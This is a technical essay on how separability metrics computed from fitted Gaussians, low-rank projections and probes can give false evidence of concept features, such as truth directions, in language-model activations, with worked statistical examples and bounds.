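# False evidence of internal features from separability metrics: Gaussian fits, low-rank projections and the tests that expose them

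## What separability metrics measure and what they are used to claim

A separability metric measures how far apart two groups of data points are. Interpretability researchers apply such metrics to a neural network's internal states. They collect the states produced by inputs with and without some concept, such as true and false statements, and compute a distance between the two groups. If the distance is large, they usually conclude that the network represents the concept, or has a "feature" for it. But sometimes the distance is an artefact of the calculation, or it is real but caused by something other than the concept.

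### From activations to a claim about the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers for each token, called the activation. In Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-13B, d is 5,120. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and "activation" here usually means the value of that total after a given layer.

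In *The Geometry of Truth*, for example, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements that were clearly true or clearly false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They copied single activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a nearly identical false one, and measured how far each copy moved the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Activations at the punctuation mark ending the statement were among those with a large effect, so for LLaMA-2-13B they kept the layer-15 activation at that mark, one vector per statement. They plotted these vectors in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. True and false statements fell into visibly different regions.

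The points in such a picture are samples from two probability distributions, one over the activations of all true statements of this kind and one over the activations of all false ones. Statisticians call these class-conditional distributions. A claim about the model is a claim about these distributions, not just about the statements a researcher happened to collect.

The argument that separable activations show a model represents a concept goes back at least to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which introduced the linear probe, a small classifier trained to read a label from the activations at one layer. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) explicitly states that if a probe can separate examples of a concept from unrelated examples, this is "evidence that the model has learned the concept". *Understanding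 Large Language Models* (2026) goes further, describing a probe that sorts truths from lies with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and inferring that the model "is determining the truth of a statement" in its early to middle layers. Operators could then use the probe to filter out falsehoods.

The conclusion itself is plausible. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false. Keeping track of truth helps to predict what comes next in such text. The model first memorised individual facts and later, over a longer stretch of training, came to separate true from false along a line. Larger models could well encode truth too, but that doesn't make a given metric good evidence that they do.

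### What "far apart" means

One natural way to define the distance between two classes is by how well they can be told apart. Suppose an ideal classifier knows both class-conditional distributions exactly and must name the class of a single activation, which is equally likely to come from either. Its error rate is the Bayes error, the lowest that any classifier could reach. The Bayes error is 50% if the two distributions are identical and zero if they do not overlap.

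Write p and q for the two densities. At any point the guesser picks the class with the higher density there, and goes wrong in proportion to the lower one. Hence

Bayes error = ½ ∫ min(p, q).

Total variation (TV) measures the same thing from the other side. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one region, and it equals ½ ∫ |p − q|. Since min(p, q) = (p + q − |p − q|)/2, and each density integrates to 1, the integral of the minimum is 1 − TV. For equally common classes, then,

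Bayes error = (1 − TV)/2.

Suppose a single number is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 for false statements and at 3 for true ones. The two curves cross at 1.5, so the best rule calls everything above 1.5 true. This rule misclassifies 6.7% of false statements and 6.7% of true ones, so the Bayes error is 6.7%. The total variation is 93.3% minus 6.7%, or 0.866, and (1 − 0.866)/2 also gives 6.7%.

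Many papers instead report the AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In the example, the difference between a random true draw and a random false draw is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so it is positive with probability 0.98, which is the AUC. If the centres are one standard deviation apart, the AUC drops to 0.76 and the error rises to 31%. With no separation, the AUC is 0.5.

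AUC, though, describes a score rather than the two distributions that the Bayes error describes, so a poor score can fail to separate classes that lie far apart. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) tests EigenScore, a published score for detecting hallucinated answers, on three model families. The histograms for truthful and hallucinated answers overlap almost completely, and the AUC is at chance. Yet a linear readout of the middle layers does find the difference, as the paper's title indicates.

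### The metrics in use

Researchers don't know the true densities of a 5,120-dimensional activation, so they compute substitutes. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) divides the distance between the two class means by the spread within the classes, at each layer of 35 models. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) uses KL divergence, the average log-ratio of two densities, with Gaussians fitted to 100 sentences per class after PCA reduces the activations to 50 dimensions. *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad, 2026) chooses a layer by a ratio of mean difference to spread, then trains a probe there to test whether knowledge questions and reasoning questions leave different traces.

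Bhattacharyya distance, minus the logarithm of the overlap between two densities, is much rarer in work on language models than probes or mean differences. It is easier to find in neighbouring fields. *CoSeP* (2025) uses it to decide which components of an image network to prune, and *Cross-Linguistic Rhythmic and Spectral Feature-Based Analysis of Nyishi and Adi* (2026) uses it to compare the sound of two Indian languages. Both papers compute it from fitted Gaussians, as Ponde and colleagues do with KL divergence, so the two metrics can fail in the same ways.

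These numbers are not interchangeable. Henry warns that two layers with the same mean-to-spread ratio can differ in how well the best classifier would do. The ratio can also change greatly while the best classifier's error stays the same. Suppose one coordinate of an activation follows the two normal curves above, and the other 5,119 coordinates are independent noise with standard deviation 1, distributed identically in both classes. The Bayes error is still 6.7%, because a classifier can ignore the noise, but Henry's ratio pools the spread of all the coordinates, so it falls from 3 to 3/√5,120, about 0.04. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) takes high values of a squared version of this ratio to mean that factual and hallucinated states are linearly separable. That is reasonable if the value is really large and is computed from the true means and covariances, but a small value is no evidence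 that the classes coincide.

### True value, estimate and four ways to go wrong

Each of these metrics has a true value, fixed by the two class-conditional distributions, and an estimate computed from a sample. The two differ even in the best case. If you draw two sets of 100 numbers from the same standard normal distribution, their averages will differ by about 0.11 on average, although the true difference is zero. An activation has thousands of coordinates, and a distance adds up the chance differences in all of them. If a concept counts as represented according to a metric, but the measured separation comes from the method and not from the activations, the result is a phantom feature.

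A separability metric can give false evidence of a feature when it assumes the wrong shape for the data. A metric built on fitted Gaussians measures the distance between two smooth, bell-shaped distributions, even though real activations can form several clusters. In the smallest LLaMA-2 model, Marks and Tegmark found that activations for comparisons of numbers clustered by surface details, such as whether the word "eighty" occurred. Gaussians fitted to such clusters may lie further apart, or closer together, than the clusters do.

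Another cause is too few independent examples. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad had 1,600 exam questions, 100 from each of 16 subjects. As a control, they split the subjects alphabetically into two groups of eight, a distinction there is no reason for a model to represent. A probe on OLMo 3 7B trained on questions from every subject scored 0.802 on this split, with an apparent p-value of 0.0001. The score is macro-F1, an average over the two classes that is about 0.5 for guessing. On subjects left out of training, the score was 0.574 and the p-value 0.228. The probe had learned to recognise subjects, and because all the questions in a subject shared a label, there were only 16 independent examples.

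A researcher who computes a metric at 40 layers and reports the largest value is also partly reporting luck. If each layer had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 87%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. The same problem arises when a researcher picks a subspace because the labelled examples separate in it, then measures the separation on those examples. A fair test has to account for this selection. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), for instance, tests its truth direction on fresh data against a baseline that allows for the choice of layer.

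A confound, by contrast, produces real separation that is attributed to the wrong property. The two sets differ in length, format, topic or wording as well as in the concept, and the metric picks up that difference. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trained classifiers on the text of the Marks and Tegmark statements, using only short runs of letters and words and no language model. The classifiers did little better than guessing on most of the sets, but they reached 0.97 to 0.99 on the number comparisons. Wording can predict truth there because a sentence that begins "Ninety-four is larger than", for example, is nearly always true. A probe's 99% accuracy on those sentences is therefore very little evidence that the model represents truth.

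### Three claims in one word

"The model represents truth" can mean that the model's activations on true and false statements differ, that truth is what distinguishes them, or that the model uses this difference to produce its answers. A separability metric directly measures only whether the activations differ.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses simple arithmetic to show that even perfect separation does not establish which concept a score measures. In the example, T is 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if not, and N is 1 if it praises the food and 0 if not. The scores T and T + 0.5N both have an AUC of exactly 1, because the second score is at least 1 for every review that praises the service and at most 0.5 for every other review. Only the second changes when the reviewer's opinion of the food changes. Klein then trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B using reviews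 in which the two opinions agreed 90% of the time. Among probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best, rewriting only the remarks about food shifted the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the classes.

A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect plausibility, since true sentences also tend to be likely ones. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negation. In their statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, but at −0.63 once "not" is inserted. A probe trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge, so the truth probes cannot be detecting probability alone. Garg tested transfer by training a text-only classifier on the number comparisons. It scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where the published truth probes scored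 0.97. This is good evidence that the probes detect something more general than wording, but weaker evidence that they detect truth, because Marks and Tegmark used uncontroversial statements, for which "true" and "commonly believed" coincide. However, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* cites earlier work in which probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones.

Whether the model uses the difference is a causal question, so answering it requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark took directions from probes trained on the city statements and added them to the activations of false Spanish-vocabulary statements. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels the false statement true as confidently as it labels a true one). In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from the mean of the false activations to the mean of the true ones scored 0.77. The direction from a logistic-regression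 probe scored only 0.13, although the two probes classify these statements about equally well. The mean-difference direction from the likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, even though its probe classifies statements as true or false poorly. The strong link between truth and probability in the vocabulary statements may partly explain this score, but Marks and Tegmark leave the question open.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, similarly tested how much of what a published truth probe detects affects the model's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, and removed groups of these directions from Gemma-2-9B while it answered "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. Removing directions that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped up to 27% of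 the answers. Removing equally large groups that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random groups flipped 1%. Many of the directions this probe relies on therefore have little effect on the model's answers.

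## Bhattacharyya distance and KL divergence computed from fitted Gaussians

More data makes the fitted mean and covariance more accurate, but it does not make the activations Gaussian. With unlimited data, every fitted mean and covariance would be exact, and any remaining error would come from assuming a Gaussian shape.

### Definitions and closed forms

For two densities p and q, the Bhattacharyya coefficient is

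BC = ∫ √(p q).

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. The Bhattacharyya distance is −ln BC. The KL divergence from p to q is

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p ln(p/q),

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is the average strength of the evidence that a single draw from p gives for p over q. Swapping p and q generally changes the value, and if p puts any probability where q has none, the value is infinite.

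For Gaussians, both integrals have closed forms. Write Δ for the difference between the two means, Σ₁ and Σ₂ for the two covariance matrices, and Σ for their average. Then

Bhattacharyya distance = ⅛ ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ + ½ ln( |Σ| / √(|Σ₁| |Σ₂|) )

KL(1‖2) = ½ ΔᵀΣ₂⁻¹Δ + ½ [ tr(Σ₂⁻¹Σ₁) − d + ln( |Σ₂| / |Σ₁| ) ]

where |·| is the determinant, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the number of dimensions. Each formula has a mean term, which is zero when the means coincide, and a covariance term, which is zero when the covariances coincide.

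If the covariances are equal, ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ is s², where s is the Mahalanobis separation. This is the distance between the means in units of within-class spread, allowing for correlations. The Bhattacharyya distance is then s²/8, and the KL divergence is s²/2 in both directions. For two normal curves with means three standard deviations apart, the Bhattacharyya distance is 1.125, the Bhattacharyya coefficient is 0.32 and the KL divergence is 4.5 nats.

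### From overlap to Bayes error

For Gaussians with equal covariances, the Bayes error is the area of the normal tail beyond s/2, which is 6.7% at s = 3. If the covariances differ, there is no general formula, as Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, points out. The coefficient is a convenient substitute because it bounds the error from both sides. For equally common classes,

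½ (1 − √(1 − BC²)) ≤ Bayes error ≤ ½ BC.

The upper bound holds because the smaller of two positive numbers is at most their geometric mean, so ∫ min(p, q) ≤ ∫ √(pq). The lower bound follows from a lemma that *One-Bit Distributed Mean Estimation with Unknown Variance* (2025) proves. The proof writes |p − q| as |√p − √q|(√p + √q) and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the product. This gives a total variation of at most √(1 − BC²), and the Bayes error is half of one minus the total variation. At s = 3 the bounds are 2.7% and 16.2%, a wide interval around the exact error of 6.7%.

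KL divergence gives a lower bound on the Bayes error but no useful upper bound. BC is always at least e^(−KL/2), so a small KL divergence means that the classes overlap heavily and the Bayes error is high. The error can also be high when the KL divergence is large. If one class puts 0.1% of its probability where the other has none, and is otherwise the same, the KL divergence from it to the other class is infinite while the Bayes error is 49.95%.

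These inequalities hold for any two distributions, Gaussian or not, if BC is their true coefficient. A researcher who instead uses the coefficient of two fitted Gaussians gets valid bounds on how well a classifier could separate those Gaussians, but the bounds may not hold for the activations.

### One outlier in a hundred

Let class A follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In class B, 99% of samples follow the same distribution and the other 1% follow N(0, 100²), whose standard deviation is 100 times as large. One coordinate of an activation could resemble this example if it behaved identically on true and false statements, except that one false statement in a hundred contained an odd symbol and produced a huge value.

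The variance of B is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.99, so the fitted Gaussian for B has a standard deviation of 10.05. Both means are zero, so the Bhattacharyya coefficient of the two Gaussians is √(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) = √(20.1/101.99) = 0.44. The fitted curves cross at ±2.16. Class A falls outside those points 3.1% of the time and the fitted B falls inside them 17.0% of the time, so the fitted Bayes error is their average, about 10%. Judging by the fits, it looks as if a good classifier could get nine out of ten cases right.

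The true densities differ only in the 1% component, so their total variation distance is at most 0.01. Its exact value is 0.0097, and the Bayes error is 49.5%. The density of B is at least 0.99 times the density of A everywhere, so the true Bhattacharyya coefficient is at least √0.99 ≈ 0.995.

| | Fitted Gaussians | True distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya coefficient | 0.44 | 0.995 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.81 | 0.005 |
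| Bounds on Bayes error from the coefficient | 5% to 22% | 45% to 50% |
| Bayes error | 10% | 49.5% |
| KL divergence from A to B | 1.81 nats | at most 0.01 nats |
| KL divergence from B to A | 47.7 nats | 49.9 nats |

The true error lies far outside the interval computed from the fitted coefficient, and the fitted distance is about 160 times the true distance. The fitted distance comes entirely from the covariance term because the means are equal.

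The Gaussian estimate of the KL divergence from A to B is wrong for the same reason. The formula gives ½(1/100.99 − 1 + ln 100.99) = 1.81 nats, but the true value is at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, because B's density is never below 0.99 times A's. The formula is nearly right for the divergence from B to A, however. The log-ratio of the densities averages about 4,990 nats over the outliers, which typically lie about 100 standard deviations from the centre of A. The outliers make up 1% of class B, so they contribute about 50 nats, and the other 99% contributes almost nothing. The true KL divergence from B to A is therefore about 50 nats, even though the classes are almost impossible to tell apart.

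Averaging the two directions, as researchers often do to make KL divergence symmetric, doesn't help. The average is about 25 nats for both the fitted Gaussians and the true distributions. Two Gaussians with equal covariances and a KL divergence of 25 nats would have a Bayes error of 0.02%.

More dimensions make the fitted result worse. Suppose activations have ten coordinates and the same 1% of class B is a hundred times as wide in all of them. The ten covariance terms add up, so the fitted coefficient is 0.44 to the tenth power, about 0.0003, and the supposed upper bound on the Bayes error is 0.015%. But 99% of class B is still identical to class A, so the total variation cannot exceed 0.01 and the Bayes error is at least 49.5%.

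In the one-dimensional example, the fitted Gaussians give a nearly optimal classification rule, which assigns a value to class A if it lies between −2.16 and 2.16 and to class B otherwise. The rule gets 3.1% of class A and 96.0% of class B wrong, an average of 49.5%, which is within about 0.01 percentage points of the lowest possible error. The formula mispredicts this error rate, so a researcher who counted the rule's mistakes on fresh data would discover the problem at once.

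Work on misspecified classifiers mostly concerns the decision rule, not the error rate that the fitted model predicts. For example, *Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning* (Yang, Eminyan et al., 2025) uses a KL divergence to bound the extra error from classifying with a model of the data instead of the true distribution. This divergence is between the true distribution and the model, not between the two classes. A small value means that the classifier loses little accuracy by using the model, but it doesn't show that the classes are far apart.

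The example applies to *CoSeP*, a pruning method for image networks. It fits a one-dimensional Gaussian to each component's activations on each class, then converts the distance between the fitted Gaussians to a bounded score, the Jeffries–Matusita (JM) score. This score is usually defined as 2(1 − BC) and ranges from 0 to 2. For classes A and B, it would be 1.11 with the fitted Gaussians and about 0.01 with the true densities. Bounding the score prevents very large distances from dominating an average, but it doesn't remove the error introduced by the Gaussian fit.

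### What means and covariances can guarantee

The outlier example is extreme, which leaves open how far a Gaussian fit can mislead in general. In *Bounds on the Bayes Error Given Moments*, Frigyik and Gupta (2011) study how high the Bayes error can be when only the class means, or only the class means and variances, are known.

If only the class means are known, the Bayes error can be arbitrarily close to 50%, however far apart the means are. Both classes can have almost all of their probability at the same point, with the small remainder of each far enough away to give that class any required mean.

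Known variances limit this trick, because probability placed far away raises the variance. For example, two classes with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 3 can each have 4/13 of their probability at the midpoint, 1.5, with the rest of the first class at −0.67 and the rest of the second at 3.67. A value of −0.67 or 3.67 identifies the class, but at 1.5 a classifier can only guess, so the Bayes error is half of 4/13, or 15.4%. The Gaussian formula gives 6.7% for the same means and variances. When the variances are equal and the means are s standard deviations apart, this construction has a Bayes error of 2/(4 + s²).

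Frigyik and Gupta conclude that the Gaussian assumption is "fairly optimistic", and increasingly so as the variances of the two classes move apart. They also expected that someone could construct pairs of classes with even more overlap. For a single coordinate and two equally common classes, a later theorem rules this out. Nishiyama (2022), in *Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance Given Means and Variances*, proves that the total variation is at least

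a² / ((σ₁ + σ₂)² + a²),

where a is the difference between the means and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. With equal standard deviations this is s²/(4 + s²), so the Bayes error is at most 2/(4 + s²), exactly the value that Frigyik and Gupta's construction reaches.

That guarantee applies to an ideal classifier that knows both distributions. The guarantee is weaker for a linear classifier chosen from the means and covariances alone. In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) find the linear boundary with the smallest worst-case error over all distributions that have the given means and covariances. With equal covariances and equally common classes, the boundary lies halfway between the means. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/(1 + s²/4) of either class can lie on the wrong side. At s = 3, this bound is 31%.

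The table compares these limits with the Gaussian formulas for equal covariances. Limits above 50% appear as 50%, since guessing does that well.

| s | Bayes error if Gaussian | "Upper bound" from the fitted coefficient, ½e^(−s²/8) | Highest possible Bayes error, 2/(4 + s²) | Worst case for the linear classifier, 1/(1 + s²/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 44.1% | 40.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 30.3% | 25.0% | 50% |
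| 3 | 6.7% | 16.2% | 15.4% | 30.8% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 0.00003% | 0.0002% | 1.9% | 3.8% |

At s = 5, the Bhattacharyya upper bound computed from fitted Gaussians is 2.2%, but distributions with the same means and covariances can have a Bayes error of 6.9%. At s = 10, the two figures differ by a factor of about 10,000. Although the worst cases are contrived, with activations sitting on two points, a researcher who knows only the means and covariances cannot rule out errors of this size. A claim of near-perfect separation therefore also needs evidence about the shape of the distributions.

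Even so, a large s does guarantee some separation, which makes the mean term of the Bhattacharyya distance more trustworthy than the covariance term. Let M be the mean term, ⅛ ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, computed from the true means and covariances. Nishiyama's theorem implies that the Bayes error is at most 1/(2 + 4M), for distributions of any shape in any number of dimensions. Projecting both classes onto the direction Σ⁻¹Δ leaves M unchanged, and the theorem then bounds the error on the projected values. Since projection cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, the bound also holds for the full activations. With M = 1.125, the bound is 15.4%, as before.

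The covariance term has no such guarantee. Nishiyama also shows that if the means are equal, the total variation can be arbitrarily close to zero no matter how different the variances are. This happens in the limit of the outlier example, as a smaller and smaller share of one class lies further and further out. It cannot happen when both classes are Gaussian. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018) proves that for one-dimensional Gaussians the total variation is at least 1/200 of the relative difference in variance, or 1/200 if that difference exceeds 100%. So a difference in variance implies some separability only if something else is known about the shape of the distributions.

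Ponde and colleagues compared pairs of text categories in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, and in the older model BERT-large. For computer science sentences against lines from Shakespeare, the covariance term made up 43% of the symmetric Gaussian KL divergence in GPT-OSS-20B and 40% in BERT. For tweets with and without hate speech, it made up 93% to 94%, so only 6% to 7% came from the mean term, which would guarantee separability if it were large. These percentages don't show how large the total divergence was.

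Ponde and colleagues shuffled the labels 1,000 times and measured how far apart the two covariance matrices were each time, rather than relying on the KL divergence. For the hate-speech pair, the difference under the true labels had a p-value of 0.025 in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.130 in BERT, and they concluded that neither model reliably separated the two kinds of tweet. That conclusion seems right, because each covariance matrix came from only 100 sentences in 50 dimensions, and sampling noise alone can produce a positive covariance term. Even a tiny p-value would have shown only that the covariances differ. Class A and class B in the outlier example have very different variances, and with enough data a test would almost certainly detect this.

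### Separation that the Gaussian formulas miss

Fitted Gaussians can also hide a difference between classes. Suppose one class takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, and the other takes the value 0 with probability 3/4 and the values −2 and 2 with probability 1/8 each. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so their fitted Gaussians are identical. The Bhattacharyya distance and KL divergence between the fits are therefore zero, and the fitted Bayes error is 50%. But the classes have no value in common, so the true Bayes error is zero.

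Frigyik and Gupta left open how low the Bayes error can be for an arbitrary list of known moments. If the known moments are the mean and variance of a single number, the error can be zero, because infinitely many two-point distributions share any given mean and positive variance, and one can always pick a distribution for each class so that the two do not overlap.

Something similar could happen in a network. Suppose a model records three independent yes-or-no properties of a sentence, each as +1 or −1 along its own direction, and the researcher's concept is "an even number of these properties are present". The sentences with the concept occupy four corners of a cube, and those without it occupy the other four. Both groups have mean zero, and within each group any two of the three coordinates are uncorrelated, so the covariances are also equal. The fitted Gaussians therefore coincide, even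 though a classifier that uses all three coordinates can separate the two groups without error. There is reason to doubt that such a model represents the concept itself rather than just the three properties from which it could be worked out. But a Gaussian distance of zero cannot settle that, because it would also be zero if the activations contained no information about the concept.

### KL divergence on activation profiles and histograms

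Ponde and colleagues compute KL divergence without fitting Gaussians. For two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, they take the activations just before the final layer and divide each entry by the sum of all entries. The resulting numbers are non-negative and add up to one, so they have the form of a probability distribution. To make a concept's "blueprint", they average the activations of 100 reference images of the concept and normalise the average in the same way. The KL divergence from an image's normalised activations to a blueprint is meant to measure how well the image fits the concept.

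Computing a KL divergence from normalised activations treats each neuron's activation as the probability of some event, but there is no obvious event, since the network does not pick one neuron at random in proportion to its activation. The result is better understood as a dissimilarity between two vectors, and the bounds that connect KL divergence to Bayes error do not carry over to the classes of images.

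Normalising also discards the overall size of the activations. If two neurons average 1 and 3 on one concept and 10 and 30 on another, both profiles are (0.25, 0.75) and the KL divergence is zero, although the activations differ tenfold. Comparing two blueprints also ignores the spread within each class, so it gives the same value whether the images of each concept cluster tightly around their average or scatter so widely that the classes overlap. Finally, the value depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the activation space doesn't change the values given by the Gaussian formulas, but it changes the profiles and can produce negative entries, for which the logarithm is undefined.

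The profiles can still be useful. Ponde and colleagues compared images with the blueprints of their own class and of other classes, and found that cats, dogs and cars each matched their own best. They also built a blueprint from images of Indian roads, then measured Turkish images and held-back Indian images against it. The Turkish images had consistently higher values, with the held-back images providing a baseline for judging them. In the same test with a blueprint of sleeping cats, the values for standing cats and held-back sleeping cats largely overlapped. This measure therefore didn't separate the two poses well, but the network may still distinguish them, since two sets of images can be equally far from a blueprint in different directions.

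Language-model activations can be negative, so Ponde and colleagues use a different method for them. For each neuron, they sort its activations on each class's sentences into a histogram with 50 bins, using the same bin edges for both classes. They compute the KL divergence between the two histograms and average it over neurons. This method compares actual probabilities, those of a sentence's activation falling into each bin, and doesn't assume that the activations are Gaussian.

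The average KL divergence ignores how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons each take the values +1 and −1 equally often in both classes, but their signs always match in one class and always differ in the other. Each neuron has the same histogram for both classes, so the average KL divergence is zero, even though the two neurons together identify the class perfectly. A Gaussian fitted to both neurons would detect the difference, because their covariance is positive in one class and negative in the other. Ponde and colleagues recognise this limitation and add their covariance analysis partly to address it.

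Outliers also distort histograms, though usually in the other direction. With bins of equal width, one extreme value stretches the range so far that almost all the other values fall into one or two bins, which hides any difference among them. Empty bins, which are hard to avoid with 100 sentences and 50 bins, can instead inflate the divergence. If a bin contains sentences from the first class and none from the second, the KL divergence is infinite unless the researcher adds a small constant to every bin, and the result then depends on that constant.

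### The case for the Gaussian formulas

If the class-conditional distributions are Gaussian, the formulas are exact, and a method that avoids the assumption is unlikely to do better with the same data. The formulas also need little computation. ImageNet, a standard image collection, has 1,000 classes, which form 499,500 pairs. To use all the pairs, *CoSeP* would need a separability score for each pair at each component of the network. With the Gaussian formula, each score requires only two means and two standard deviations.

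Henry uses a ratio of mean distance to spread instead of fitting a full Gaussian, but gives similar reasons for preferring a closed-form measure: it needs no training, is numerically stable and allows comparison across layers. Henry avoids the Mahalanobis distance because it requires inverting a covariance matrix, which is unreliable in high dimensions without some correction. Let R be the distance between the means divided by the square root of the average total variance within the classes. Nishiyama's bound for several dimensions then makes the total variation at least R²/(4 + R²), whatever the shapes of the distributions. For R = 3, the total variation is again at least 69%, and the Bayes error is at most 15.4%. For R = 0.5, the lower bound is only 6%, so it is of little use for the small ratios that noise in thousands of coordinates tends to produce.

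A researcher who suspects heavy tails can still use a closed form. Nielsen replaces the geometric mean in the Bhattacharyya bound with other means and obtains formulas for distributions with heavier tails than the Gaussian. One is for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no variance, so a Gaussian fit would not converge even with unlimited data. For two Cauchy distributions with the same centre and scales of 10 and 50, the true Bayes error is 26.8% and Nielsen's bound is 37.3%, which is a loose but valid upper bound. The bound holds only if the activations follow the chosen family, so the researcher still has to check the shape of their distribution.

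The Gaussian formulas are probably best used to compare layers, since an error that is the same at every layer does not change which layer ranks highest. Rescaling or rotating the activations does not change the Gaussian Bhattacharyya distance or KL divergence, so layers with activations of different scales can still be compared. But the comparison assumes that the class distributions are about equally close to Gaussian at every layer. If a few inputs from one class produce extreme values at layer 20 but not at layer 10, the fitted distance can rise between the two layers even though the classes are no easier to tell apart.

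## How closely language-model activations follow a Gaussian distribution

Individual coordinates of a language model's activations often have roughly bell-shaped distributions. But a few values can be thousands of times larger than the rest, and these can dominate a Gaussian fitted to whole activation vectors. Published measurements of normality disagree, largely because researchers have tested different things.

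### Measurements for and against

The most direct evidence that activations are approximately normal comes from studying one concept at a time. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) fed labelled texts to several models, including Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2, and recorded one activation vector per text, mostly from the penultimate layer. In Llama and GPT-2 they used the last token, where the model predicts the label. For each label, such as "sports" in a set of news stories, they examined each coordinate, or "neuron", separately. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Across five datasets, the average kurtosis in Llama was between 3.2 and 4.0. The average skewness was close to zero, but this is weak evidence of symmetry because left-skewed and right-skewed coordinates cancel out in an average.

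Haider and colleagues also computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative curve of the data and that of a normal distribution. They counted a coordinate as practically normal if the gap was at most 0.1. Between 91% and nearly 100% of Llama's coordinates passed, depending on the dataset. This limit is loose enough to admit distributions with much heavier tails than a normal distribution. The logistic distribution has a KS gap of only 0.023 from the normal distribution with the same mean and variance, but its kurtosis is 4.2, and values more than five standard deviations from its mean are about 400 times as common.

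In *Expected Attention*, Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025) plotted hidden states from layers 16 and 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, and from Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, with the best-fitting Gaussian overlaid. The fit looks good by eye, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers, but they ran no formal test. They wanted to predict which stored tokens the model would attend to later, so that software could delete the others from memory. A Gaussian can be accurate enough for that even if its tails are wrong.

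Singh (2026), in *RDQ*, applied a KS test to each layer of LLaMA-3-8B. Singh reports that 27 of the 32 layers failed at the 5% level but lists six that passed, so the true number is probably 26 or 27. At layer 23 the distribution had two peaks, with a p-value of 0.003. Singh doesn't state how many values went into each test, or whether they came from one coordinate or many. In small GPT-2 and Pythia models, if all of a layer's coordinates go into one histogram, a curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian, such as the logistic, usually fits best, and the histogram often has small extra peaks on either side.

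### Why the measurements disagree

One reason is sample size. With n independent values, a KS test at the 5% level rejects a fully specified normal distribution if the gap exceeds about 1.36/√n. With 1,000 values, this threshold is 0.043, so the test would usually miss the logistic distribution's gap of 0.023. With 10,000 values, it is 0.014, and the test would almost always reject. A limit of 0.1 would be the 5% threshold for a sample of only about 185 values.

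The same layer could therefore fail Singh's test and pass the one in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. If Singh's normality test used 1,024 samples, as the calibration step did, a p-value of 0.003 implies a gap of about 0.056, well within the limit of 0.1. Tokens from the same text also resemble each other, so a test that treats them as independent gives p-values that are too small.

Pooling can also create heavy tails. Suppose every coordinate is exactly normal with mean zero, but half have a standard deviation of 1 and half have a standard deviation of 3. A histogram of the pooled values has a kurtosis of 4.9. These heavy tails come from mixing the two groups, so they are not evidence against normality in any single coordinate.

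*Sliding Networks* (2026) standardises each activation vector of a small model separately and examines the distribution of its entries. The 768 entries of a residual-stream vector look close to normal, but inside the first block's feed-forward network, just before the nonlinear step, the kurtosis exceeds the normal value by 29 to 79. Neither result shows whether a class is Gaussian, because a class-conditional distribution describes how activations vary from input to input. For example, a vector could have perfectly normal-looking entries and be identical for every input.

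### Massive activations

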